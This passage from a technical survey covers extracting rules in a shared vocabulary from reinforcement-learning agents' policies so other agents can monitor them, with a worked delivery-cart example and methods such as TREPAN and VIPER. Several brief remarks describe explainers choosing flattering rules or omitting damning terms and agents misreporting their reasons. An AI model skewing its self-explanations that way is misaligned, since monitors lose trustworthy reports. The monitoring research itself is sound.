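# Extracting rules in a shared vocabulary from learned agent policies, so that other agents can monitor them

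## What the monitoring agent needs and who is involved

A software agent that has learned its behaviour from experience usually acts through a neural network, which the agents working beside it cannot read. One remedy is rule extraction, which translates the agent's decisions into if-then rules in a vocabulary the other agents already share, so that they can use the rules to monitor it. This work draws on machine learning, knowledge representation (stating facts in a form that a program can reason with) and multi-agent systems, in which several programs act and communicate in a common environment.

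### Policies and weights

Most of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes the standard setup. At each time-step the agent is in a state, described by a list of features. It chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, and it tries to maximize its total reward over time. It learns a policy, a function that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. A deterministic policy π assigns one action to each state, π(s) = a, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability in that state, π(a|s), and the agent samples from these probabilities. If the agent sees only part of the state, as most robots do, that part is its observation.

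If there are only a few states, a designer can write the policy down as a table. With camera images or continuous sensor readings, no table is large enough, so developers approximate the policy with a neural network. The network performs a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. The weights have no labels. A network that steers a delivery cart may well react to people, but usually no single weight in it represents "person".

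Unlike a human reader, a monitoring program can load the weights, run the network and, if the policy is deterministic, obtain exactly the action that the agent would choose. Translating the policy into rules is still useful for two reasons. First, the operator may refuse to hand over the network, and a copy helps only a program that receives the same input, down to the same camera frame at the same moment. Second, a copy gives the action for only one input at a time, while a monitor needs to check such things as whether the cart ever drives on with a person two metres ahead. That question covers a great many inputs, and its terms, "person" and "two metres", do not appear in an array of pixels.

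Developers can make an agent learn a readable policy from the start, or they can let it learn an opaque one and then fit a surrogate, a separate readable policy that imitates the original. In a review of more than 250 papers, Saulières lists 54 works on policies that are readable from the start and 34 on surrogates. Half of the surrogates are decision trees and only two are rule sets, although each path through a tree can be read as a rule. An extracted rule set is also a surrogate, so even when a monitor relies on the rules, the agent still chooses its actions with its network.

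### Ontologies and the rules bound to them

In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary. It contains classes (Person, Vehicle), properties that connect or describe their members (a speed, a distance to something) and the logical relations between them, for instance that every Forklift is a Vehicle. A program given a norm about vehicles can use that relation to conclude that the norm applies to forklifts, even if nobody has entered that fact.

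As for the rules, *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* uses a common notation, a ← c₁, …, cₙ, which means: take action a if conditions c₁ to cₙ all hold. The method in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) relies on rules partly because they can describe a portion of a policy and leave the rest open. A rule is bound to an ontology when its conditions use only terms of that ontology. Written out in words, such a rule might be:

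*If a person is near the cart, then the cart stops.*

A rule of the same form could instead use raw inputs, such as "if input 212 exceeds 0.4 and input 9 is below 0.1, choose output 2". This rule may describe the network just as accurately, but an agent with a different camera cannot use it. Standard formats for rules in a shared vocabulary include OWL (the Web Ontology Language) and SWRL, a rule language built on OWL.

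A grounding function connects the sensors to the vocabulary: it determines from raw observations which terms hold at a given moment. For "near", it might compare a distance sensor's reading with a threshold. If the explainer's threshold is two metres and the monitor's is three, they will expect different behaviour from the cart even though they have the same rule.

### A cart that stops for people

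For example, suppose a cart moves slowly or fast, and a person stands 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres ahead of it. These eight states are equally likely. The cart has learned to stop when the person is 1 metre away if it is moving slowly, and 3 metres away or less if it is moving fast, which is sensible because it needs more room to brake at speed. Otherwise it goes. The vocabulary it shares with other agents has a single term, Near, which holds when the person is 2 metres away or less.

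| Speed | Distance to the person | Does Near hold? | Action under the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 m | yes | stop |
| slow | 2 m | yes | go |
| slow | 3 m | no | go |
| slow | 4 m | no | go |
| fast | 1 m | yes | stop |
| fast | 2 m | yes | stop |
| fast | 3 m | no | stop |
| fast | 4 m | no | go |

The other agents receive the rule set *stop if Near, otherwise go*. The second half is a default that applies whenever the first half does not.

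### Explained agent, explainer and monitor

The cart is the explained agent. The explainer is whoever extracts rules from the cart's learned policy and publishes them. The monitor is the agent that receives the rules and uses them to predict or check what the cart does. It could be the program that controls traffic at a crossing, or another cart.

The explainer can be the cart, its operator, the monitor or a third party such as an auditor. They differ in what they can access. An operator has the network and can query it for an action in any state, including states that rarely occur on the floor. An outside monitor may have only traces, which are recorded sequences of observations and actions. Traces can be enough to build an explanation. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fitted a local readable surrogate to observed states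 and actions alone, then had a language model turn it into prose. But a trace contains only the states the agent visited. The possible explainers also have different incentives. For example, an operator may prefer rules that make the cart look careful.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats explanation as a process as well as a product. It follows an older view from the psychology of explanation, which it takes from a 2019 survey by Miller, that one party can attribute a cause alone but explaining requires an exchange. In *Not just for humans* (2020), the computer scientist Andrea Omicini defines explanation more narrowly, as an act of the explainer only, which neither requires nor guarantees that the recipient understands. The narrower definition has a practical advantage for monitoring, because one can test a published rule set against the policy without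 knowing which monitor will use it. The exchange matters again when a monitor finds a term that it cannot ground and has to ask about it.

### Predicting, checking and noticing change

Suppose a second vehicle reaches the crossing and detects a person one metre in front of the cart. Near holds, the rule gives "stop", and the vehicle can plan on a stationary cart. For this use, the rules must above all be right in the states that occur often. There is some evidence that explanations improve prediction, but it comes from human readers. In the user study by Zhang and colleagues, participants predicted an agent's future actions more accurately when they had the explanations. A software monitor applies the rule mechanically and doesn't have to understand prose. Its success depends on whether the rule describes the cart's behaviour correctly and whether the vehicle and the cart ground Near in the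 same way.

Checking conduct against a norm is a different task, because a norm states what an agent ought to do and an extracted rule describes what it does. For example, a site norm might forbid any vehicle to move while a person is Near. The rule uses the same term, so the monitor can compare the two before the cart moves, and it finds that the rule satisfies the norm. But the cart itself complies only if its policy agrees with the rule in the states the norm covers, and those states may be so rare that they barely affect the average agreement between policy and rule. A monitor can also apply the norm directly to the trace, without an extracted rule, but then it detects a violation only after the cart has committed it.

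Rules can also serve as a record of how the agent used to behave. The monitor compares each new stretch of trace with them. If mismatches become more frequent, the operator may have retrained the cart, a sensor may have failed, or the cart may have met new situations. The monitor can tolerate some errors in the rules, provided it knows how often they failed when they were new. Developers already do something similar with their own agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) evaluates and explains how policies develop during training, for both single and multiple agents. A monitor in the field has to detect whether the policy has changed, though, whereas a developer following a training run already knows that it is changing.

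### Where the idea of explanation between agents comes from

Research on explainable AI has mostly been aimed at human readers. In *Towards XMAS* (explainability through multi-agent systems), Ciatto, Calegari and colleagues (2019) at the University of Bologna and the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Western Switzerland made an early proposal to involve other agents. They considered networks of household and industrial devices, each with its own opaque predictor, and proposed wrapping every predictor in an agent that extracts logical rules from it and holds them as its knowledge. The agents would use logic as a common language to compare, correct and complement one another's rules by argumentation, a structured exchange of claims and counterclaims. An agent could ask others for rules it lacked without needing the underlying data, which the law often forbids companies to pass on.

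This was a research programme with a diagram of goals and dependencies but no experiment, and much of its purpose was still to make such systems understandable to people. Ciatto and colleagues also noted that a malicious or faulty agent could inject false knowledge into the whole society of agents, and they suggested tamper-resistant ledgers and reputation records as a defence.

A year later Omicini, who had co-written the programme, reversed its order of audiences, arguing that agents should explain themselves "first of all to other agents". His example is a legal support system in which one agent has learned from databases of cases and another reasons over a symbolic version of the law. They have to understand each other well enough to agree on a proposal before any human decision-maker sees it. Agent communication languages, the field's standard message formats, already provide a shared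 syntax and ontology, but they do not by themselves make an agent's reasoning visible. Omicini argues that this is a problem in open systems because agents are generally opaque, designers cannot assume that they are sincere, and trust and reputation scale badly. Insincerity is a problem for explanations too, since an agent that misreports its beliefs can also misreport its reasons.

Also in 2020, Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, gave the idea a formal shape. They write I_A(X), a number between 0 and 1, for how easily agent A can assign a meaning to an object X. Explaining X means producing another object X′ = E(X), ideally with I_A(X′) > I_A(X). When the object is a model M, say a policy, its explanation M′ should meet two conditions:

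- Δf(M, M′) < δ, where Δf measures the difference in performance between the two models and δ is a small tolerance;
- I_A(R′) − I_A(R) > ε, where R and R′ are representations of M and M′, and ε is the gain in clarity that one demands.

If M is a policy and M′ is a rule set, a natural choice for Δf is the share of states in which the two give different actions. The gain in clarity is harder to quantify. Ciatto and colleagues offer no way to measure I_A and say that only the ordering matters. The subscript A indicates that clarity depends on the recipient. For example, "Stop if Near" is clear and useful only to a monitor that can ground Near.

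The project EXPECTATION was meant to turn these ideas into working systems. Groups in Italy, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Turkey planned to run it from April 2021 to March 2024. Its agents were to learn from different data and start from different assumptions and ontologies. The project plan, *EXPECTATION* (Calvaresi, Ciatto and colleagues, 2021), separates intra-agent explainability, where an agent extracts rules from its own predictor and presents them to its user, from inter-agent explainability, where agents exchange the extracted rules and negotiate over conflicts. The planned test case was a nutrition adviser.

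Later work by some of the same researchers still tended to treat the recipient of an explanation as human. *A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations* (Ciatto, Magnini and colleagues, 2023) defines 13 types of message, including "why" and "why not", and describes a software library for them, PyXMas. The party asking the questions is commonly a human user who has received a recommendation. Work with language models has since returned to exchanges between programs alone. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), a trading agent sends a risk-managing agent machine-checkable claims about each proposed trade, such as its intent and whether its risk is within the limit. Those claims concern one action at a time, whereas a rule set has to describe what a policy will do in states that have not yet occurred.

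Logic is the common language proposed throughout this line of work, but it supplies only the grammar. Two agents that can both read if-then rules can still misunderstand each other if one has the term Near and the other reasons about braking distance. In their 2020 framework, Ciatto and colleagues note that the parties may first need to establish a common taxonomy to understand each other.

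## Choosing the shared vocabulary and testing whether it suffices

Rules can distinguish two situations only if the vocabulary has a term that holds in one and not in the other. In the cart example the only term is Near, so no extraction method can produce a rule that treats a slow cart differently from a fast one. It therefore makes sense to choose and test the vocabulary before extracting any rules.

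### Who chooses the terms

A suitable ontology often already exists. *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State* (Beaumont, Yan and Collier, 2025) repeats the usual advice to ontology developers to reuse existing ontologies where possible and to write down competency questions, questions that a program using the ontology should be able to answer. On the cart's site, one such question might be whether a vehicle will move while a person is ahead of it. Other agents can probably already ground the terms of an established ontology, but its developers did not have this policy in mind and may have left out the distinction the policy depends on.

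The monitor can also propose the terms. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for agents whose internals nobody can inspect. The recipient of the explanation writes a discretiser, a function that turns each observed state into a short list of predicates (true-or-false statements) in terms they understand. The method then counts how often the agent takes each action in each discretised state. If the result is too complex or too unreliable, the recipient changes the predicates and repeats the count.

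An explainer with access to the policy can more easily find out which distinctions matter. However, it may choose terms that the monitor cannot ground, or leave out a term that would make the agent look bad.

### Levels of abstraction

Two agents may also describe the same decision at different levels of detail. Beaumont, Yan and Collier consider agents with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, in which a program explicitly stores what it takes to be true, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. They distinguish the implementation level, whose concepts belong to one programming platform, from the design level, whose concepts belong to a whole type of architecture such as BDI. Above both they put a domain level with concepts common to all agents. "Domain" is a slightly misleading name, since the concepts at this level are as general as "what" and "how" and have nothing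 to do with traffic or warehouses. The mapping for BDI agents looks like this:

| Domain level | Design level | Implementation level |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Rule | |
| What | Action | External action, internal action |
| What | Event | |
| What | Belief | Belief from source, internal belief |
| What | Intention | |
| How | Plan | |
| Wish | Desire, goal | |

In their example, a car brakes for a pedestrian whom the car behind it has not detected, and the second car asks why. The cars run on different platforms, Jason and ASTRA, but both are BDI agents, so they can communicate at the design level. The first car has stored six events in Jason's terms, from the percept to the external action. It translates the relevant events into a belief (pedestrian at crosswalk), a goal and an intention (slow down), and an action (brake), then sends these to the second car. A BDI agent and an agent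 built on a language model would have to use the higher domain level.

Beaumont and colleagues have not evaluated this design. They call their analysis preliminary, have yet to define the relations between the classes or build a prototype, and warn that translating between levels may lose or distort meaning. They also point out that a detail such as "pedestrian at crosswalk" may need a further ontology about roads. This second ontology matters more for a monitor, because a monitor can do little with the information that the other car holds a belief unless it can also ground what the belief is about.

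The right level depends on the recipient. *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of MAS*, which continues the work on levels, argues that, among people, designers need explanations of a system's architecture, while domain experts and end users need explanations that leave it out. By the same reasoning, an agent such as a vehicle at a crossing needs terms about people, speeds and distances.

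### Terms about the world and terms about the agent

Near describes the world, whereas a term like PersonDetected, which holds when the cart's camera software reports a person, describes the agent's internal state. If the software mistakes a cardboard cut-out for a person and the cart stops, a rule with PersonDetected correctly predicts the stop, but a rule with Near does not, because no person is there. However, an outside monitor can ground PersonDetected only if the cart reports it, and then it has to trust the report. World terms are therefore safer for monitoring, while internal terms are more useful for finding out afterwards why a prediction failed.

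Beliefs and intentions are another difficulty, because a neural network, unlike a BDI program, does not store them as separate items. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute them to the agent based on its observed behaviour. The recipient proposes a desire, such as delivering soup, and the method computes how strongly the agent seems to intend it at any moment. They admit that these attributions may not be completely right, but defend them as practical.

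### From sensor readings to terms

Whatever the terms are, someone has to supply the grounding function. The simplest kind is a hand-written predicate, like the two-metre threshold for Near. It is easy to inspect and share, but it requires a sensor that measures the quantity the predicate tests.

If measurements exist but nobody has named the important ranges, one can divide each measurement into bins. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for CartPole, a standard test in which a program balances a pole on a moving base. They set two thresholds each for position and angle and four each for the two velocities, which gives 12 true-or-false terms. An algorithm can also place the thresholds where the agent's actions change. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues object that the resulting terms may need explaining too. For example, a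 decision tree's threshold between "sugar low" and "sugar high" may not match anyone's idea of high sugar. However the thresholds are chosen, the monitored agent and its monitors need the same bins, as in Liu's 2026 study, which uses a shared set of bins that stays fixed.

If the input is a camera image, there may be no measurement to compare with a threshold, so developers train a detector instead. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the form π(s) = f(g(s)), where g predicts the concepts and f chooses an action from these predictions alone. They requested labels only for images on which several trial detectors disagreed. They needed at most 500 labels in each of three simple environments, 3,000 in the Atari game Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. An earlier method had used between 1 million and 15 million.

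Ye and colleagues' results also suggest that a detector should learn from the states that the explained agent visits. An untrained agent sees different situations from a competent one, so they collected new images as the policy improved. When they collected images only once, reward in an image-based version of CartPole fell from 100% to 53% of the maximum.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, needs no training for each term. When Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to supply the labels, it was wrong about 13% of concepts in a grid world with moving obstacles, 30% in one with a key and a door, 82% in Boxing and 87% in Pong. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones are much better at identifying objects. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, identified objects highly reliably. Relations between objects, such as "a person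 is near the cart", remain substantially harder. The system looks for relations only among the objects it has already identified, so an error about an object also affects the relations it finds.

### How detector errors enter the rules

Suppose a detector for Near is wrong in a share e of cases and is equally likely to be wrong in every state. With correct values, the rule set *stop if Near, otherwise go* agrees with the policy in a share f = 6/8 of states. A wrong value of Near always switches the prediction from one action to the other, so agreement becomes

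f(1 − e) + (1 − f)e.

With e = 0.1 this is 0.70 instead of 0.75. The sum has a second term because an error in the detector occasionally cancels an error in the rule.

Every rule that uses Near inherits this error, and a rule with more conditions inherits more errors. If five detectors are each right 95% of the time and err independently, all five are right only 77% of the time. Some of these errors are harmless, for instance when another condition of the rule fails anyway.

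Raman and colleagues analyze the same problem using pairs of states. If two states differ in one term, a detector for that term with accuracy δ gives them different values when it is right about both or wrong about both, which has probability δ² + (1 − δ)². This is about 0.91 at 95% accuracy and about 0.75 at 85%. In their CartPole experiments, policies restricted to such terms never scored above 43 out of 100 with 85% accurate detectors, but reached 77 with three terms and 95% accurate detectors.

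These calculations assume that errors fall at random. Raman and colleagues also prove that if an adversary can choose where the errors fall, even near-perfect detectors may fail to separate the two states that differ most in their consequences. Real detectors can fail in this way without an adversary if their errors are concentrated in important cases. For example, a detector could be right in 95% of images but miss everyone who is crouching.

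Experiments with planners illustrate how few wrong truth values it takes to make a plan fail. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) turned predicates into yes-no questions ("Is the agent holding a bowl?"), put them to vision-language models and passed the answers to a conventional planner. In a world of coloured blocks, this method solved 46% of tasks, against 9% when the models chose the actions directly. In a simulated household, it solved only 5%, against 34%, because errors compounded and the robot could see only part of the scene. *SkillWrapper* (2025) found in experiments with real robots that one wrong truth value can be enough to make a plan fail. A monitor that predicts only the next action is less vulnerable to such errors than a planner, which needs a whole sequence of actions to work, but a single misjudged term may still make its prediction wrong.

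### The best fidelity that a vocabulary allows

Even with perfect detectors, a vocabulary sets a ceiling on fidelity, which one can calculate without having any rules. Let g(s) be the list of truth values that the grounding function assigns to state s, and put all states with the same list into one cell c. A rule set has to choose the same action throughout a cell, because its conditions cannot tell the states in it apart. Call this action h(c). The fidelity of the rule set is then

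F(h) = Σ_c P(c) · P(h(c) | c),

where P(c) is the probability that the agent's state lies in cell c, and P(a | c) is the probability that the policy chooses action a given that it does. The choice in one cell does not affect any other cell, so the best rule set simply takes the policy's most frequent action in each:

F* = Σ_c P(c) · max_a P(a | c).

This is the best achievable fidelity. A rule set can reach it if the rule language can express negation, since each cell can then have its own rule. But n true-or-false terms can produce 2ⁿ cells, so this may take many rules, and a conveniently short rule set may stay below F*.

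If the policy is deterministic, F* equals 1 exactly when no cell the agent visits contains states with different actions. Raman and colleagues define a good set of concepts by almost the same condition, but they apply it to the optimal policy rather than to a given agent's policy. If the policy is stochastic, F* may stay below 1 even with a perfect vocabulary, because nobody can predict the outcome of a random choice.

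Statisticians call 1 − F* the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve with the given inputs. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) use this idea to judge economic theories. They divide a theory's improvement over a naive guess by the improvement that the best possible prediction from the same features would bring. Similarly, if a rule set's fidelity is well below F*, better rules can be extracted using the same terms. If its fidelity is close to F* but still too low, the vocabulary needs to be improved.

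### The ceiling for the cart

The cart's eight states are equally likely, so one can find F* by counting the states in each cell that have that cell's most common action.

| Vocabulary | Number of cells | States with the most frequent action, by cell | Best achievable fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 3 + 3 | 6 of 8 |
| Near, Fast | 4 | 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 | 6 of 8 |
| A term for each of the four distances | 4 | 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 | 6 of 8 |
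| WithinStoppingDistance | 2 | 4 + 4 | 8 of 8 |

With Near alone, the rule set *Stop if Near, otherwise go* fails when the cart is slow and the person is 2 metres away, and when the cart is fast and the person is 3 metres away. It is therefore the best rule set for this vocabulary.

Adding Fast leaves the ceiling at 6 of 8, even though the policy depends on speed. When the cart is slow and Near holds, it stops at 1 metre and goes at 2. When it is fast and Near does not hold, it stops at 3 metres and goes at 4. In both cases a rule can be right only half the time. Fast still helps a monitor somewhat, because all the errors now lie in these two cases. The monitor can rely fully on the rules in the other two and treat the cart as unpredictable in these.

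Finer distances do not help either. At both 2 and 3 metres, a slow cart goes and a fast cart stops, so a term for either distance covers both actions. Moving the threshold of Near would not help, because no term that depends on distance alone can separate more cases than the four distances together.

WithinStoppingDistance depends on both distance and speed. It holds at 1 metre if the cart is slow and at up to 3 metres if it is fast. This one term separates the states perfectly. The four distances together with Fast would also separate them, but that takes more terms and longer rules. Adding terms therefore does not always help, and one term that captures what the policy responds to can replace several that do not.

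The same thing happens with real data. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up strings of eight coin flips, then tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Predictions using all seven flips were better than a naive guess. Predictions using only flips four to seven, which can form 16 combinations, achieved 36% of that improvement. Predictions using only the number of heads among the seven, which has eight possible values, achieved 59%. In a study of drones, designed features raised the fidelity of the rules from 78.2% to 97.9%.

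However, a high ceiling does not help if the monitor cannot ground the term. To ground WithinStoppingDistance, it has to know the cart's speed and how far ahead the cart stops at that speed. If it gets the term wrong at random in more than a quarter of states, its predictions will be worse than with a perfectly grounded Near. One remedy is to form the cells from the output of the monitor's own detector, because F* then includes the detector's errors. The formula also does not rule out terms that simply restate the policy's decision. A term that means "the cart's network has chosen to stop" also gives 8 of 8, but an outside monitor cannot use it to predict what the cart will do.

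### Choosing from a list of candidates

When there are many candidate terms, testing every combination takes too long. Raman and colleagues select a quarter of the available terms in each environment, which for a grid world with 44 terms means more than seven billion possible selections. Their algorithm instead looks for terms that separate states with different consequences. It measures the difference between states s and s′ as

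D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|,

where Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect, with later rewards discounted, if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If ε is the largest such difference within any cell, the best policy over the chosen terms loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in expected reward, where γ is the discount factor. For a typical γ of 0.99 this is 20,000 times ε, so the guarantee is very loose.

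The experiments are more encouraging. With perfect detectors, policies trained on the selected terms earned 159% more reward in CartPole than policies trained on terms chosen by the best simpler method, 28% more in the grid world and 44% more in simulated insulin dosing, though the algorithm did poorly in Pong. On a collection of bird images, it picked the same 112 of 312 attributes that researchers had chosen by hand, but so did a method that just ranks attributes by how much they vary.

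A monitor, however, needs to know what the agent will do even when the choice makes no difference to reward. If the cart can pass a pillar on the left or the right for the same reward, selecting terms by their consequences is unlikely to separate the states in which it goes left from those in which it goes right, but an oncoming vehicle needs to know which way it will go. Selecting terms by F* is therefore better for monitoring. Neither method can select a term that is missing from the list, since that requires discovering new concepts.

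### Estimating the ceiling from a log

The probabilities in the formula are unknown in practice, but one can estimate F* from logged decisions before learning any rule. One applies the grounding function to each logged observation and sorts the decisions into cells. The estimate is the number of decisions that match the most frequent action in their cell, divided by the total number of decisions. The calculation does not require access to the network, so an outside monitor with good traces can do it too.

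The estimated ceiling tends to be too high, especially when cells contain few decisions. For example, the policy stops half the time in the cell where the cart is slow and Near holds. With a single logged decision, the most frequent action accounts for 100% of the cell. With two, the average is 75%, because the two decisions agree half the time. With a hundred, it is still about 54%. Extra terms divide the log into smaller cells, so the bias favours large vocabularies. In a short log, adding Fast may well appear to raise the ceiling when it does not.

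*Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* (Braga-Neto, 2009) reviews theory showing that if one uses the same data to choose the most frequent actions and to score them, the estimated error is on average no higher than the Bayes error, while the resulting table's true error on new data is on average no lower. It is therefore better to choose the actions on one part of the log and score them on another. This held-out estimate of F* tends to be low and the same-data estimate tends to be high, so on average the true value lies between them. Braga-Neto also describes a peaking effect, in which adding terms never lowers the ceiling, but the accuracy that one can learn from a fixed amount of data rises and then declines. One analysis he reviews, which is deliberately general and tends to overstate the data needed, gives a minimum of 60 samples for three true-or-false terms.

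Fudenberg and colleagues had about 164 strings for each of the 128 possible sequences of seven flips. A robot's log may look larger but contain less information, because consecutive moments are nearly identical. For this reason, Ye and colleagues kept only a random selection of the states their agents passed through. But the number of cells that occur is often far below 2ⁿ, because many combinations of terms are physically impossible and a trained agent visits only some of the rest.

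The estimate also holds only for the conditions in the log. If the cart rarely met anyone at 2 metres while moving slowly or at 3 metres while moving fast, Near would seem almost perfect, but the ceiling would drop when the cart moved to a busier floor where both situations were common.

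## Distilling the policy into a decision tree

Once the vocabulary is chosen, the explainer has to find the rules. The most common method is to distil the policy into a decision tree, which means training a tree to imitate the network. Each internal node of the tree tests one condition and sends the state down one of two branches, and the leaf at the end gives an action.

### How a path becomes a rule

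Suppose the cart's vocabulary contains Fast, Within1m and Within3m, where the last two hold if the person is at most 1 metre or 3 metres away. A tree could test Fast first, then Within3m if the cart is fast and Within1m if it is slow. It would end in "stop" where the second condition holds and in "go" where it does not. To read off the rules, one follows each path from the top to a leaf, collects the test results as conditions and takes the leaf's action as the conclusion:

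- stop ← Fast, Within3m
- go ← Fast, not Within3m
- stop ← not Fast, Within1m
- go ← not Fast, not Within1m

These rules match the policy in all eight states. Each state follows exactly one path, so the rules cover every state and never conflict. A shorter version keeps the two stop rules and adds "otherwise go". If a path tests the same measurement several times, the conditions merge into a range. For example, a distance above 1 metre, at most 5 and at most 3 becomes a distance between 1 and 3 metres.

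Developers already read trees this way. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) distils a policy that decides when an overloaded language-model service should give users lower quality. It turns each leaf of the tree into a row such as "demand surge, class is parser → tier 1".

The rules use the shared vocabulary only if the tree's tests do. The explainer therefore needs two descriptions of each state: the raw observation, which the policy uses to choose an action, and the grounding function's list of truth values, which the tree must use to predict that action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a similar setup for the video game Pong, in which the network took images as input and the tree used measurements such as the ball's position and speed.

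### Querying the network or reading its weights

A tree learner of this kind treats the network as a black box, submitting inputs and recording the outputs. Other extraction methods work from the network's weights. Several methods from the early 1990s derived rules by treating each hidden unit (an intermediate calculation in the network) as if it were either on or off. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) reports that these rule sets were typically far too complex to understand. Many other methods worked only with a special type of network or a special training procedure.

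Two years earlier, Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* had treated extraction as a learning problem instead of a search through possible rules. The network's outputs serve as the correct answers, and since the network can label any number of inputs, the learner never runs out of examples.

Querying now dominates, mainly because it works with any policy, regardless of the network's size or training. An operator can also answer queries without handing over the weights. Querying also helps a monitor because the learner can use whatever terms the explainer gives it, whereas a method that reads weights naturally produces rules about the network's own inputs, such as pixels. But querying provides evidence only about the inputs that the learner has tried.

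### TREPAN

The 1996 paper introduced TREPAN, the template for most later work. TREPAN relabels the network's training examples with the network's own predictions, then grows a tree. At each node, it can generate as many more inputs as it needs, all satisfying the tests above that node, and use the network to label them. An ordinary tree learner has fewer and fewer examples as it moves down the tree, so it chooses the lowest tests from only a few. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test.

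TREPAN expands the most promising node first. It scores a node n as

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that receives 40% of inputs and is right on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and is right on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN works on it first. A test may also take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", which can replace several ordinary tests.

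Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal nodes and tested them on four classification tasks. Fidelity was 94.1% for heart disease, 95.9% for congressional votes, 92.4% for protein-coding DNA and 85.7% for another DNA task. On the protein-coding task, the tree had 10 internal nodes on average, while a standard learner trained directly on the data needed 155 and was slightly less accurate.

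However, TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can generate combinations that never occur. The network's answers to such inputs mean little, and fitting them may add useless tests to the tree. The tasks also consisted of unrelated cases, whereas an agent's action affects which state it meets next.

### Why a log is not enough

When a policy makes a sequence of decisions, a tree fitted to a log of its states and actions often fails once the tree controls the agent. Suppose the cart's policy always brakes in time, so the log contains no case of a fast cart 1 metre from a person. If the tree brakes slightly late, the cart ends up in exactly that state, for which the tree had no training example. The tree may then make a worse mistake, which takes the cart even further from the states in the log.

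Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, corrects this by letting the tree act and asking the original policy what it would have done. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, builds on DAgger and works as follows:

1. Run the current controller for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round the controller is the original policy, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
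2. Ask the original policy for its action in each of these states, and add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from this collection, choosing states more often if a wrong action there could be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.
5. After the last round, keep whichever tree performs best in validation.

For Pong, they ran 80 rounds with 10 episodes each.

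However, the network drives the cart, not the monitor's tree, so a log of the network's decisions contains the states in which the monitor will usually have to predict an action. Aggregation is still useful if the monitor has to predict several steps ahead, because each predicted action determines the next predicted state. It also provides examples of unusual states, such as those after someone has pushed the cart. A simpler way to get such examples is to disturb the policy's actions and record how it recovers, as Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) did in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student project on balancing a pole.

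### Weighting states by what is at stake

In step 3, VIPER chooses a state s with probability proportional to

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward expected from s under the original policy and Q(s, a), as before, is the total if the agent takes action a first. The weight is the loss from taking the worst action once. If the two available actions have values 10 and −90, and the policy takes the better one, the weight is 10 − (−90) = 100. If the values are 10 and 9, it is 1. When both states are equally common in the collection, the first appears about 100 times as often in the training set.

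The weighting makes the trees much smaller for a given reward. To reach the perfect score of 21 in Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger without weights needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459.

The weight is rather crude when there are more than two actions. If three actions have values of 10, 9 and −90, the weight is 100, even if the tree only ever confuses the first two and loses 1 each time. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* instead measures the loss from the action the tree chooses.

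Weighting can also make a tree describe the policy less accurately. Suppose the cart's tree has only the term Near, and the penalty is 100 for driving on where the policy would stop and 1 for stopping where it would go. The four states outside Near are equally common. The policy goes in three of them and stops in the fourth, where the cart is fast and the person is 3 metres away. An unweighted tree chooses "go" outside Near. After weighting, the fourth state accounts for 100 of every 103 examples from outside Near, so the tree chooses "stop". It also chooses "stop" inside Near, so its rule is that the cart always stops, and its fidelity falls from 6 of 8 states to 4 of 8. This tree would be a cautious controller, but a monitor that relied on it would wrongly conclude that the cart never drives past anyone.

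An explainer who wants the tree to predict well should therefore fit it without these weights, or at least report its unweighted fidelity. An outside explainer may be unable to use the weights anyway, because they require the policy's Q-values. Bastani and colleagues use log action probabilities when no Q-values exist, but someone who sees only the chosen actions has neither.

### What VIPER's guarantee covers

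Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee for Q-DAgger, a more general algorithm from which they derive VIPER. With high probability and after enough rounds, one of the policies it has trained satisfies

R(π̂) ≥ R(π) − Tε − Õ(1),

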